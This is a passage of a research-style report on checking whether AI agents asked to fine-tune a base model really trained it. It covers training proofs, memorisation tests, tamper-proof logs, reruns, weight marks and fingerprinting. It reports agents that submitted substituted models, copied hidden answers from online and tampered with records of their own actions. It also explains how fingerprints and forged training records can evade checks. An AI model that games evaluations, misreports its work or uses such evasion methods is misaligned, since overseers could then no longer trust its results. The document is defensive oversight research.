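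With an agent, the base model already fixes the starting weights, so the seed only has to set the order of the training examples. The operator could also choose *r* itself, after the agent sends it a hash of the data. That would protect against a copied record. Suppose a stranger publishes a fine-tune together with its data, settings and checkpoints. Every segment would replay correctly, because the training happened, but the examples would almost certainly be in the wrong order for the operator's seed.

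*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, suggests committing to the training settings in advance as well. An agent can't sensibly do this at the start, because it finds its settings by trial and error. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the scientist experiment freely, then publish a full plan for one candidate run before carrying it out. An agent could do the same if it left enough time for a final run.

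### What a model remembers from recent training

Choi and colleagues also found a cheap way to check every segment without repeating it. A model tends to do slightly better on examples it has just trained on than on similar examples it has never seen. They measure this for an example *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on *d*),

where held-out examples are ones that the trainer set aside and did not use. Some text is simply easy to predict, so *M* can be high before the model has seen it. The more useful number is the change over a segment:

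Δ = *M*(*d*, *W*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *M*(*d*, *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.0 at the checkpoints before and after a training segment, while the loss on one example falls from 2.9 to 2.7. Then *M*, the average held-out loss minus the loss on the example, rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and Δ, the change in *M*, is 0.2. If *M* rises like this for most of the examples listed for the segment, the model probably trained on them during that segment.

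Choi and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. They also used checkpoints from Pythia, a family of models whose developer published the exact order of the training data. On average, the models had memorised a segment's data most strongly at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, and the memorisation then faded. The effect was stronger in larger models. Near the end of training, it was still visible in the Pythia model with a billion weights but faint in the one with 70 million.

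To test whether the recorded order is right, the verifier finds the median Δ across the whole dataset, then counts how many examples from the claimed segment are above it. If the order is wrong, each example has about a 50% chance of being above the median, and 65 or more of 100 examples would be above it only about 0.2% of the time.

A related calculation gives an upper bound on how much of the claimed data the trainer could have skipped. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so a tenth of them should have a Δ as low as the lowest tenth of held-out examples. If only 2% of the claimed examples have a Δ that low, the trainer skipped at most about 20% of them. In the GPT-2 tests, this distinguished complete segments from segments with as little as 5% of the data missing. The bound was too loose to be useful on the smallest Pythia model.

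These tests can take as little as 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. The verifier samples 1% of the examples and calculates four sets of losses: on the claimed examples before and after the segment, on a random sample of all the training data, and on the held-out data. Calculating the loss on an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%. Replaying suspicious segments takes additional compute.

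Choi and colleagues tested a case similar to an agent that trains for a while and then switches to someone else's model. They built a training record from nine checkpoints of one GPT-2 run followed by checkpoints from another. The weights changed abruptly where the two runs were joined, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the data from before that point. In another experiment, they inserted checkpoints that had not come from training. The loss looked normal, but the memorisation pattern was missing, which they could detect by sampling only 1% of the data.

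Replays can reveal extra data that the trainer left out of the record, whereas memorisation tests can't, because the verifier has no copy of that data to test. Replays detected the extra data when a single segment contained 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more in the form of computer code. Choi and colleagues warn that someone could still escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to only a few segments.

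It is uncertain how well these tests would work on an agent's fine-tuning run. The experiments used pretraining on billions of tokens, and the results are mostly plots, with no false positive rate for the whole procedure. An agent may make several passes over a few thousand examples, and Choi and colleagues say that the tests may need adjusting for small datasets repeated many times. Memorisation also doesn't show which model the run started from. If an agent fine-tunes the official instruct model, the resulting model will have memorised the agent's data too, so the operator still has to check the first checkpoint.

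### Records that someone has forged

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take at least as much computing power as training the model. Other researchers then forged records that passed the original check using less computing power. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that a different kind of check, which looks only at statistics of the recorded checkpoints, was also vulnerable.

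A plausible training record, such as a smooth loss curve, is weak evidence that an agent trained a model. Nguyen and colleagues tried three statistical detectors on the training measurements from partly made-up runs. The detectors rated a made-up run as more unusual than an honest one at most 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The defences from Choi and colleagues address the main known weaknesses, and an operator can apply most of these defences more strictly than an outside verifier could.

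| What is false in the record | What would expose it | What an operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights chosen to suit the finished model | A fixed starting point | Compare the first checkpoint with the base model it supplied |
| Data chosen to suit weights the trainer already had | A data order fixed in advance | Choose the random part of the seed |
| Checkpoints that training did not produce | Replays and memorisation tests | Replay on the same type of processor |
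| A jump from one run to another | A large change in the weights, or lost memory of earlier data | Replay the segment with the largest change |
| A little undeclared data in a few segments | A replay of one of those segments | Replay more segments, though a sample may still miss them |

Forging the data has attracted particular attention because it would let a trainer deny using private or copyrighted material. The trainer keeps the real checkpoints but claims they were trained on different examples, then blames hardware noise for any mismatch when the training is replayed.

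In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested whether noise could plausibly explain the replay errors in a forged training record. They trained four small models repeatedly, measured the normal replay errors, and compared them with the errors from known forging methods. When every example in a batch was false, the forging errors were usually at least 10,000 times larger than the noise. With bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, they were still about 100 times larger.

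The gap was much less reliable when only one example in a batch was false. In some bfloat16 tests, the error was about the same size as the noise. The largest model had fewer than six million weights, so the exact ratios may not apply to language models. But the results suggest that a trainer would have trouble disguising a wholly different dataset and could hide a few false examples much more easily.

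Suliman and colleagues also found it hard to choose an error tolerance when the trainer and verifier use different hardware. One small model had a replay error of around 10<sup>−8</sup> on the same processor, but replaying an honest training run on a different type of processor could produce errors a hundred times larger. The error was exactly zero when the calculations ran in a fixed order on the same processor. They cite an earlier proof by Baluta and others that existing forging methods can't achieve an exact match. An operator could therefore defeat those methods by requiring bit-for-bit agreement, though someone might invent better ones.

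In more recent tests, Su and colleagues simulated a trainer that knew how the verifier would check its work and made small changes to alter selected predictions. Proof-of-learning and the memorisation method from Choi and colleagues each failed to detect the changes in at least one setting. OVIG detected them in every case, but its developers designed the tests. Altering a few predictions is a much smaller deception than replacing an entire model, so these failures don't show that either method would miss a replacement.

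### When the training data don't exist yet

Committing to the data in advance works for supervised fine-tuning, where the agent has its examples before it starts. In reinforcement learning, the model usually learns from answers it writes during training, which the agent can't hash in advance. Choi and colleagues give this as the reason their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit identified the same problem earlier. This limitation will matter more if agents turn to reinforcement learning to match the official instruct models.

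An agent could still commit to the questions, the scoring program, the settings and the random seeds. It could then save and hash each batch of answers before using it for an update. To check a segment, the operator would regenerate some answers from the recorded checkpoint, score them again and repeat the update. This extends the replay idea, and these papers did not test it on a language model. It would also require exactly reproducible text generation, because a single different token can change the rest of an answer.

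A tamper-proof log would not prove that the training took place. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning audit that links all recorded events with hashes and replays the environment's responses exactly. These checks show that nobody altered the stored record and that the environment would respond in the same way again, but not that the stated training procedure produced the record. To show that, the operator would also have to repeat the updates to the model's weights.

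### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. A developer could use one to show a verifier that a model came from a stated training procedure while keeping the data and weights secret. The verifier would not have to repeat the training, because checking the proof takes far less work than producing it.

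*VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs for an entire LoRA fine-tuning process, covering the model's predictions, the gradient calculations and the weight updates. It reports results on models with billions of weights. Such proofs come closest to what an operator wants, since they cover the path from the starting weights to the finished model.

The fastest recent results come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a method that proves only how well the finished checkpoint scores on chosen text. Liang, Guo and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model because of the computation required. For the parts of the calculation they tested, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times don't depend on the length of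 the training run, because the proof doesn't cover the run. A copy of the official instruct model would therefore pass as easily as an honest submission.

The costs of these approaches are hard to compare directly, because each paper measures something different.

| Method | What it checks | Size of the models tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | Whether each checkpoint reflects its listed data | 70 million to 1 billion weights | As little as 1.3% of training, before any replays |
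| SciCheck | Random segments, with a tolerance, plus training statistics | Up to 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining |
| ReplayAudit | Selected segments, with an exact match | Up to 14 billion weights | Training 13 to 50% slower at 7 billion weights, plus the replays |
| OVIG | Random segments, with a tolerance | Includes Qwen3 language models | 14.3% more computing, after a one-off calibration |
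| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds per proof for the parts tested |

SciCheck takes a lot of computation because the verifier has to train a reference model. The replays took less than two seconds per submission. ReplayAudit's replays can take much longer relative to the training time. In one test, Xia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model for 100 updates and planted three false entries in the record. The training took about six minutes. A random audit found one of the false entries after about two and a half minutes, when the replay gave an update size of 0.085 where the record had zero. The audit then stopped, before reaching the skipped update later in the run.

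Xia and colleagues say that a passed audit shows that the checked segments agree with the record, but not that the rest of the run was correct. A complete cryptographic proof would remove that uncertainty, but its main advantage over a replay is secrecy. An operator has little need for secrecy because it already has the weights and can require the agent to hand over the data.

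## What can the operator record or rerun without relying on the agent?

An agent that submits its own training record chooses what goes into it. The operator, who controls the agent's machine, can keep records that the agent doesn't write. For example, the machine can log every file that arrives over the network, whether or not the agent mentions the download.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) detects cheating by recording events from the software that runs a test, such as which files reached the scoring step and where the score came from. It gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, some honest and some cheating, and 96% of those verdicts were right. A language model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time.

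The gap is probably wider than an operator would usually see, because the study used only tasks where a verdict needed evidence from the run itself. The system never classified a cheating run as clean, but it wrongly flagged 3 of the 74 honest runs that got a verdict, or about 4%. If substitution is rare, that error rate is too high to justify penalising agents without a second check.

One case closely resembles substitution. An agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers online, converted them to the required format and passed all ten tests. Another agent did the work honestly and got the same score. Like a file of model weights, the submitted file contained no record of how the agent had made it.

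In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's July 2026 Hugging Face incident tampered with records of their own actions, although the investigators did not see them alter the source record behind the transcripts. An operator should therefore send its logs to a separate machine, where the agent's environment can add entries but can't edit or delete them. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that any later change breaks the chain. The operator can use logs in the agent's working folder to help explain what happened, but not to clear the agent of suspicion.

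### What to capture during the run

Five kinds of record are especially useful, and each misses some forms of substitution.

| What the operator records | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every download | A forbidden model that arrives over the network | A forbidden model that was already on the machine |
| A hash of every model file | An exact copy, even under a new name | A copy with any change to its weights |
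| Processor use | A model that would have needed more computation than the run used | A copy submitted after a real training job whose result the agent discarded |
| Checkpoints copied out during training | A wrong starting model, or a jump to someone else's weights | Distillation, because the agent really does run the training |
| The process that wrote the final file | A file that came straight from a download folder | A training program that loads a forbidden model and saves it again |

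Download records work best if all traffic passes through a server that the operator runs. Web traffic is usually encrypted, so the operator might otherwise see only that the agent contacted Hugging Face, which hosts both the permitted base model and the forbidden ones. The server can also keep a copy of every model file the agent downloads. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 1.7 billion weights takes up only 3.4 gigabytes. If the agent fetches a stranger's private fine-tune, which would not otherwise be on the operator's list of suspects, the operator can compare the saved weights with the submission's.

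A download doesn't prove that the agent used the model, so the operator still has to connect the downloaded file to the submission.

Processor use gives a rough check on whether the stated training could have happened. Full fine-tuning takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training 1.7 billion weights on 20 million tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training software running on eight H100 processors achieved about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second per processor. At that speed, the job would take one H100 a little over eight minutes. If the processor was busy for only one minute, the stated training can't have produced the model. But total processor use would probably not have exposed Kimi K2.5, because it had run several failed training jobs before it swapped the model.

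The operator can copy checkpoints to another machine during the run. This records when each one existed, so the agent can't invent them afterwards. Saving a model with 1.7 billion weights every ten minutes for ten hours would take about 200 gigabytes. The agent's program could still write false checkpoints at the time, and the operator would need to replay parts of the run to find them.

The operator can log which program wrote each file, but the last program to write the submitted model may only have copied it. In the Gemma run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 finished by copying its own trained model into the final_model folder. A copy command is therefore normal, and the operator has to trace the file back to the program that first wrote its contents. If the log also lists every file that program read, it will show when a script loads the official instruct model and saves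 it under a new name.

Where the recorder sits affects what it can record. Agents usually work in a container, which is a sealed-off part of a computer. Zheng and colleagues' recorder could not capture commands inside the container, so it copied them from the agent's stream of tool calls. It also missed some kinds of network connection. To log every file a program opens, an operator needs records from the operating system underneath the container.

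The operator also has to keep recording throughout the run, because a scan of the machine beforehand would miss anything the agent does later. In the cheating runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%.

### Running the final script again

An operator can also run the agent's final script on a clean machine that the agent has never used. Before running it, the operator installs the same software, copies over the base model and the allowed training data, and disconnects the machine from the internet. A script that needs the official instruct model will fail because the file isn't there. If the agent trained one model and submitted another, the script will run but will probably produce a model that behaves differently from the submission.

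The operator has to plan for a rerun before the agent starts. PostTrainBench doesn't require a script that rebuilds the submission, and many agents leave several versions behind. A better rule would require one command that rebuilds the final file from the base model. That command may need to cover several training stages, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 added reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning in a third of its tasks.

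For the rerun, the operator should use the data files it saved during the original run, because web pages change and agents sometimes write training examples themselves. But this rerun can't detect distillation, because if a forbidden teacher model wrote the answers in the data, the script will train on them again and produce a similar model. The operator has to check where the data came from before deciding what to allow on the clean machine.

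At the prices Rank and colleagues assume, rerunning a ten-hour job would cost up to about $30 in GPU time, and rerunning all 28 tasks up to about $840. A rerun has no agent fees and can skip failed attempts. In the Gemma run, the training job that timed out took about 5 hours 43 minutes of the 9 hours 20 minutes, so repeating everything else would take at most 3 hours 37 minutes and cost about $11.

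Rerunning 1,000 submissions at $30 each would cost $30,000. If the operator first used the test from the earlier example, which flags about 29 of the 1,000, rerunning only those would cost under $900. The operator should also rerun a random sample of the others, because the test can miss substitutions.

The operator should rerun the script rather than the agent, because the agent might choose a different method the second time. Claude Opus 4.6's function-calling scores had a standard deviation of 17.8 points, so a second attempt could easily score much lower even if the first was honest.

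### When the scores match but the weights differ

AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes repeating a run with the same random seed from getting exactly the same bits. Two legitimate runs with the same seed can produce different weights because of rounding differences.

Models that behave almost identically can have very different weights. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) compared low-rank fine-tunes of image models that differed only in their random seed. The cosine similarity between two weight updates was 0.14 to 0.24, while the similarity between the resulting changes in behaviour was 0.93 to 0.97. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* found the same pattern in its LoRA runs, whose weight updates were nearly at right angles.

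A rerun with the recorded seed should come closer than that. With LoRA, for example, the rerun begins with the same random matrix. Fine-tuning also starts from an extensively trained model. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) that tiny disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, but this effect fades quickly as training continues.

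The operator can compare the length of the rerun's update with the length of the submission's. Altaf repeated seven fine-tuning runs with a new seed and a new sample of the same kind of data, and the length changed by little more than 1% at most. Changing the kind of data had a much larger effect. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the update was 12.1 long after training on Wikipedia and 6.3 after training on the same amount of code. If a rerun produces an update half as long as the submission's, the script probably didn't produce the submission.

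The operator can also compare answers question by question, which *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls consistency. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%, for a total match of 52%. A rerun that matched the submission on 90% would be much stronger evidence than the equal scores. But any two fine-tunes of the same base model probably share some mistakes, so the operator needs to know how often other honest submissions match.

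To set a threshold, the operator could run the script 19 times with different seeds, which would cost up to $570. An honest submission would then have a 1 in 20 chance of being the most unusual of the 20. This reasoning doesn't work well for scores, because agents often train several models and submit the best one, so a rerun of an honest script will tend to score slightly lower than the submission.

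If the operator reruns the agent's training script and the resulting model scores about as well as the submitted one, that shows the script can produce a model that good, but not that it produced the submitted file. An operator who only wants to measure how well the agent can train a model can grade the model from the rerun instead. The agent would then gain nothing by submitting someone else's model, as long as the operator has checked the script's data.

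If training is exactly reproducible, the operator can rerun it and check whether the resulting weights file is identical to the submission. A match shows that the base model, data and script are enough to produce the submission. Making runs exactly repeatable on the same kind of machine may slow training only slightly. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a slowdown of 2% for Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software. However, *DASH* (2026) reports that fixing the order of operations can slow the attention calculation by up to 37.9%. Large developers also train this way. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training software is fully deterministic.

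Getting bit-identical results on different hardware is harder. Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps with identical results on AMD and Nvidia processors. Their method increased training time by 11.8 to 60.5% in their main speed tests. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and published a hash for every step, so that anyone can check a step by replaying it on a consumer processor. Their software was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than standard training. An operator that reruns scripts on the same type of processor doesn't need to accept these slowdowns.

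Rerunning reinforcement learning exactly also requires the model to generate the same text again. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives settings for repeating the generation bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one system generates text reproducibly with an overhead of about 34%, and that its developers have extended it to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

### Signed files and attested hardware

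A provenance file records where a model came from. It typically lists the hashes of the finished model and of the base model, data and code used to make it, along with the system that ran the job. That system signs the file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact text.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a statement is true, because an agent that holds the key can sign a false account of its training. The operator's system should therefore keep the key out of the agent's reach and sign only records that the system made itself.

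A signed statement about how a model file was produced can expose a substitution only if it lists every model file that the script read. The statement "This script produced this file" is true even if the script loaded the official instruct model and saved it again.

Developers can sign their official models too, but that signature would identify only an exact copy, as a hash already does.

Hardware attestation uses a key that the manufacturer builds into a chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software being loaded and signs the hash with that key. Someone elsewhere can then check that a machine with a genuine chip loaded a particular program at startup.

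In Shavit's monitoring proposal, a chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, and the hardware would attest that this software was running. Inspectors would then check whether the training the developer recorded would produce the saved weights. Shavit designed the scheme for governments that don't trust the owners of the chips, and it doesn't cover small jobs such as an agent's fine-tuning run. Many chips already in use also lack the security features this requires.

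An operator that owns the machine can already inspect it, so attestation adds little. It would help more if the operator rented the machine from a company it didn't fully trust, or had to convince an outsider that its records were genuine. A valid attestation wouldn't show that the agent started from the right model or used allowed data, unless the attested software recorded those things.

### A secret mark in the base model

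The operator can also add a secret pattern of tiny random numbers to the base model's weights before giving it to the agent. Every model trained from that copy should inherit the pattern. The official instruct model and strangers' fine-tunes won't have it, because their developers started from the public base model. A missing pattern could therefore reveal that the agent copied a private fine-tune, even when the operator has no copy of that fine-tune to compare.

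Let *B* stand for the original base weights, *M* for the secret mark and *U* for the update from the agent's training. An honest submission has the weights

*S* = *B* + *M* + *U*.

The operator subtracts *B*, which leaves *M* + *U*, and measures how well the result lines up with *M*. If the agent started from an unmarked model, only *U* is left, and any match with *M* is due to chance.

As an illustration, suppose that the model has *n* = 10<sup>9</sup> weights and that the mark is *ε* = 0.001 times the size of the training update. Nobody measured these numbers. The expected cosine between *M* + *U* and *M* is then about 0.001. Without the mark, the cosine would be zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, or about 0.00003. The expected signal, in standard deviations, is

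*ε*√*n* = 0.001 × √(10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 32.

A signal that strong would practically never occur by chance, even though the mark is far too small to noticeably affect the model's performance. A submission made by further training the official instruct model would give a signal near zero. A blend of nine-tenths official model and one-tenth honest fine-tune would keep only a tenth of the mark, giving a signal of about 3 if the overall update stayed the same size, which is much less conclusive. The mark can't reveal distillation, because an agent that distills also trains the marked base model.

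Rounding can erase a mark a thousand times smaller than the training update. In Altaf's instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the update had a length of 10.4 across roughly 360 million weights, so a typical weight changed by about 0.00055, and a mark that small would change it by about 0.00000055. In the common 16-bit format, the possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so saving the model in that format would round nearly every weight of that size back to its original value.

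The operator could store the marked model at higher precision, but the agent's software might round it when loading it. Larger changes to fewer weights should work better. If the operator secretly moved 100,000 weights up or down by 0.00012, and training changed those weights by typical amounts, the expected signal would be √100,000 × 0.00012 / 0.00055, or about 69 standard deviations, though this too is only a calculation.

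An honest agent may submit a model without the mark because it downloaded a fresh copy of the base model. PostTrainBench gives agents unrestricted internet access, and training scripts often load a model by its public name. The operator could set its download server to supply the marked copy whenever the agent requests the base model. If it doesn't, the operator should check the download log before treating a missing mark as evidence of substitution.

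A mark can also be a secret question and answer that the operator trains into the model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that turns a written description of such a pair into a small weight update, without a new training run for each mark. The generator is meant to let model providers give each customer a different mark. An operator could likewise give each run its own mark, which might reveal that one agent had submitted another agent's model.

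No published study appears to have tested planted marks on AI agents that train models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents take them, but it doesn't mark the weights. An operator could start by giving marked base models to agents in closely watched runs and counting how many honest submissions lose the mark.

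## How well do the methods withstand deliberate evasion?

Most of the models tested so far had undergone ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning or quantization. An agent that submits someone else's model may also change it to avoid detection.

Researchers have tested detection methods against three kinds of change to a model. Ordinary changes are those developers make for reasons other than evasion. Fixed disguises are meant to hide a model's source but aren't adapted to a particular test. In a targeted attack, someone who knows how a test works looks for a change that will defeat it.

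A short calculation shows why surviving ordinary changes says little about targeted attacks. Suppose a test gives a score to a model with *n* weights, and let *g* be the list of numbers that describes how quickly the score rises with each weight. A small change *E* to the weights alters the score by about *g* · *E*. If *E* points in a random direction, the typical size of that effect is

‖*g*‖‖*E*‖ / √*n*.

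If an attacker points *E* directly against *g*, the effect is ‖*g*‖‖*E*‖, which is √*n* times as large as for a random change of the same size, or about 32,000 times for a billion weights. The real factor could be very different, because fine-tuning doesn't move weights at random and the formula holds only for small changes. But ordinary training isn't aimed at the direction that hurts the test most.

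### Ordinary changes and fixed disguises

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on 149 cases from LeafBench, a benchmark that consists mostly of ordinary changes. The cases include the same models running with different system prompts and sampling settings. At a 1% false positive rate, the two methods that read the weights directly found 94% and 99% of related pairs, while the four that used only a model's answers found between 23% and 36%.

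Ordinary changes to a model can defeat some fingerprints. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by how it internally represents refusing a request. Quantization preserved this fingerprint best, while pruning and distillation weakened it significantly.

LeafBench also includes two fixed disguises. One rewrites the tester's prompts with a small model, and the other adds random noise to the output probabilities. The four methods that use answers had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.77 with these disguises, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for instruction-tuned models without them. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the AUCs much more, to between 0.51 and 0.62. The small effect of the disguises doesn't show that the methods are robust, because the methods already worked poorly without them and the disguises weren't designed to defeat these methods.

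Reordering the weights hides a copied model from direct comparison much more effectively. In their main test, Tang and colleagues found that direct comparison recognised 91.7% of related pairs and flagged no unrelated ones. They then reordered the weights of two models in three places at once. The direct cosine similarity between each model and its reordered copy fell to 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B. Five other methods, including TrFP, still gave similarities of at least 0.996.

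SELF also passed this kind of test. Zhang and colleagues reordered OPT-1.3B and separately applied the invertible changes that attention allows. The distance SELF measured between the altered and original models never exceeded 0.03, far below its threshold of 24, and the model's raw outputs changed by less than 0.001.

Robustness is useful only if the test also rejects unrelated models, because a test that called every pair of models related would catch every disguised copy. AttnDiff, a method that compares attention patterns, gave scores above 0.98 after all the fine-tuning and pruning that Tang and colleagues tried, but it also called 71% of unrelated pairs related.

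### Attacks aimed at a known test

Zhang and colleagues attacked SELF themselves by training Llama-2-7B to move away from its original fingerprint. In some runs, they also trained it on ordinary text to preserve its quality, which they measured by perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss). A perplexity of 60 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 1 in 60. They treat a perplexity above 60 as unacceptable because an older type of network does better.

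By the ninth training step, the model's quality had fallen badly, but its distance from the original was still below 17, so SELF would still have matched it to the original. Pruning gave a similar result. After Zhang and colleagues removed a quarter of the model, its perplexity was worse than the older network's, but its distance was still below 24.

These results are encouraging, but they come from SELF's own designers and from attacks on a single model. An attack that ruins a model within nine steps is also crude. A more skilful attacker might do less damage, so the tests don't establish how much quality an agent's model would have to lose to evade detection.

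Tang and colleagues ran a longer attack on their own method, TrFP. They fine-tuned Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 1,000 steps to make them look unrelated to the originals. The simulated attacker knew exactly how TrFP worked but not which 200 texts the model's owner would use, so it used 200 of its own.

The similarity fell almost to −1, which is complete evasion, on the attacker's texts, but always stayed above the threshold of 0.5 on the owner's texts. Stronger attacks reduced the similarity on the owner's texts only slightly and damaged the models more. Tang and colleagues plot the loss of quality without giving exact figures, and describe it as substantial for Falcon3-7B under the strongest attack.

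TrFP had classified all 770 pairs correctly in the main test, but nobody could have predicted either result from that. The outcome depended on whether the attacker had the test texts, so an operator should keep its texts secret and avoid reusing any that an agent could have seen. Secrecy may not be enough. The attacker practised on questions about common misconceptions, while the owner tested with texts about toxic language. Practising on a wider range of texts might have helped the attacker more.

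Nobody has reported a comparable attack on Stemma, the test based on shared mistakes. Zhang, Safronov and Martin varied the prompts and settings of deployed models and still found 93.5% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, but they assumed that nobody had altered a model to evade the test. Stemma's questions come mainly from one public exam, and the researchers warn that an attacker could change how a model answers that kind of question. They suggest using private questions or a mixture of sources.

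### An agent can hide too much

The attacks on SELF and TrFP were meant to hide a model's family. Hiding the family would help a startup that had stolen a company's model, but it could expose an agent that submits someone else's model, because an honest submission should closely resemble the assigned base model.

SELF's distances make this precise. Let *d* be the distance between two models' fingerprints, and let *B*, *I* and *S* again stand for the base model, the official instruct model and the submission. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so

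*d*(*S*, *B*) ≥ *d*(*S*, *I*) − *d*(*I*, *B*).

For Qwen2.5-7B, the official instruct model is at a distance of 0.63 from the base model. If an agent altered the official model until SELF no longer matched it, the distance between the submission and the official model, *d*(*S*, *I*), would be at least 24, so the submission would be at least 23.4 from the base model it was supposed to start from. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B by other developers were 0.6 to 1.3 from the base. Qwen's own programming version reached 21.0, but only after far more training than an agent could do in ten hours.

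Reordering has the same drawback, because honest fine-tuning keeps the hidden units in order.

An agent would therefore have to keep the resemblance to the base model while removing the signs of the official update. None of the attacks above tried to do this. How hard it is depends on which measurement the operator uses. If an agent added an unrelated change to the official update, three times as long and at right angles to it, the cosine between the submission's update and the official one would fall from 1 to 1/√(1 + 3²), or about 0.32. That is within the range Altaf found between honest runs on similar data.

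The product *rc*, which estimates how much of the official update the submission contains, would stay at 1, because the submission's update would be √10 times as long as the official one and √10 × 0.32 ≈ 1. An honest update with a cosine of 0.42 would reach the same product only if it were 2.4 times as long as the official one. An operator should therefore check the product and the length as well as the cosine. The unrelated change might also damage the model, but nobody has measured how much.

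### Tests that rely on a model's answers

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) defeated ten fingerprinting schemes, most of them completely, while keeping the models useful. All ten identify a model by sending it prompts through an interface. Most look for secret answers the owner trained into the model, and the others rely on prompts found by a search program or on a statistical pattern in the model's text.

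The attacker in that study ran the service and could interfere with what passed through it. An operator who holds the weights can run the model without such interference, so the result doesn't carry over to comparisons of weights, which the study didn't cover. It applies most directly when an agent delivers its model only as a running service.

*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) tested a simpler way to disguise a running service: deleting a small share of the characters in every prompt. Two of the methods it compared, IF and HashChain, train a model to give secret answers to secret questions. ProFLingo leaves the model unchanged and searches for odd prompts that make it give a particular answer.

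EverTracer marks a model by fine-tuning it on 100 ordinary texts. The tester later checks whether a suspect model gives those texts a higher probability than slightly reworded versions. A second model, trained on similar texts, corrects for wording that is probable only because it is common. EverTracer's threshold allows up to 5% of texts the model never saw to be mistaken for texts used in the fine-tuning.

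The table shows how many secret prompts still gave the expected answer or, for EverTracer, how many of the 100 texts it recognised.

| Method | Llama 2, full prompts | Llama 2, 5% deleted | Llama 2, 10% deleted | Llama 3, full prompts | Llama 3, 5% deleted | Llama 3, 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF | 100% | 95% | 75% | 100% | 88% | 93% |
| HashChain | 90% | 82% | 68% | 100% | 36% | 28% |
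| ProFLingo | 100% | 26% | 12% | – | – | – |
| EverTracer | 98% | 49% | 37% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

All four methods worked well on full prompts, but the deletions affected them differently. EverTracer was almost unaffected on Llama 3, but on Llama 2 with 10% of characters deleted, its AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing. HashChain's figures are rough because they rest on only ten secret questions. Deleting characters doesn't change the weights, but it would garble ordinary users' prompts too. Xu and colleagues don't report how much worse the answers became.

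An operator that runs the model itself can send the prompts intact, so changes to the weights are a bigger concern. When Xu and colleagues pruned Llama 2, EverTracer's recognition rate fell from 98% to between 13% and 72%, depending on the pruning method, and IF's fell to zero. Pruning also raised the model's perplexity.

Ordinary training can erase these marks too. After Xu and colleagues fine-tuned four marked models on 52,000 instruction examples, HashChain's mark had disappeared from all of them. EverTracer still recognised 90% of its texts in Falcon and 79% in Llama 2, but only 19% in Llama 3 and 18% in Mistral.

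A company that loses its mark in this way might miss a theft. An operator that plants the mark in the base model risks a false accusation instead, because an honest agent's training could erase it. If the operator had treated a missing HashChain mark as evidence of substitution, it would have wrongly accused an agent that had honestly trained any of those four models.

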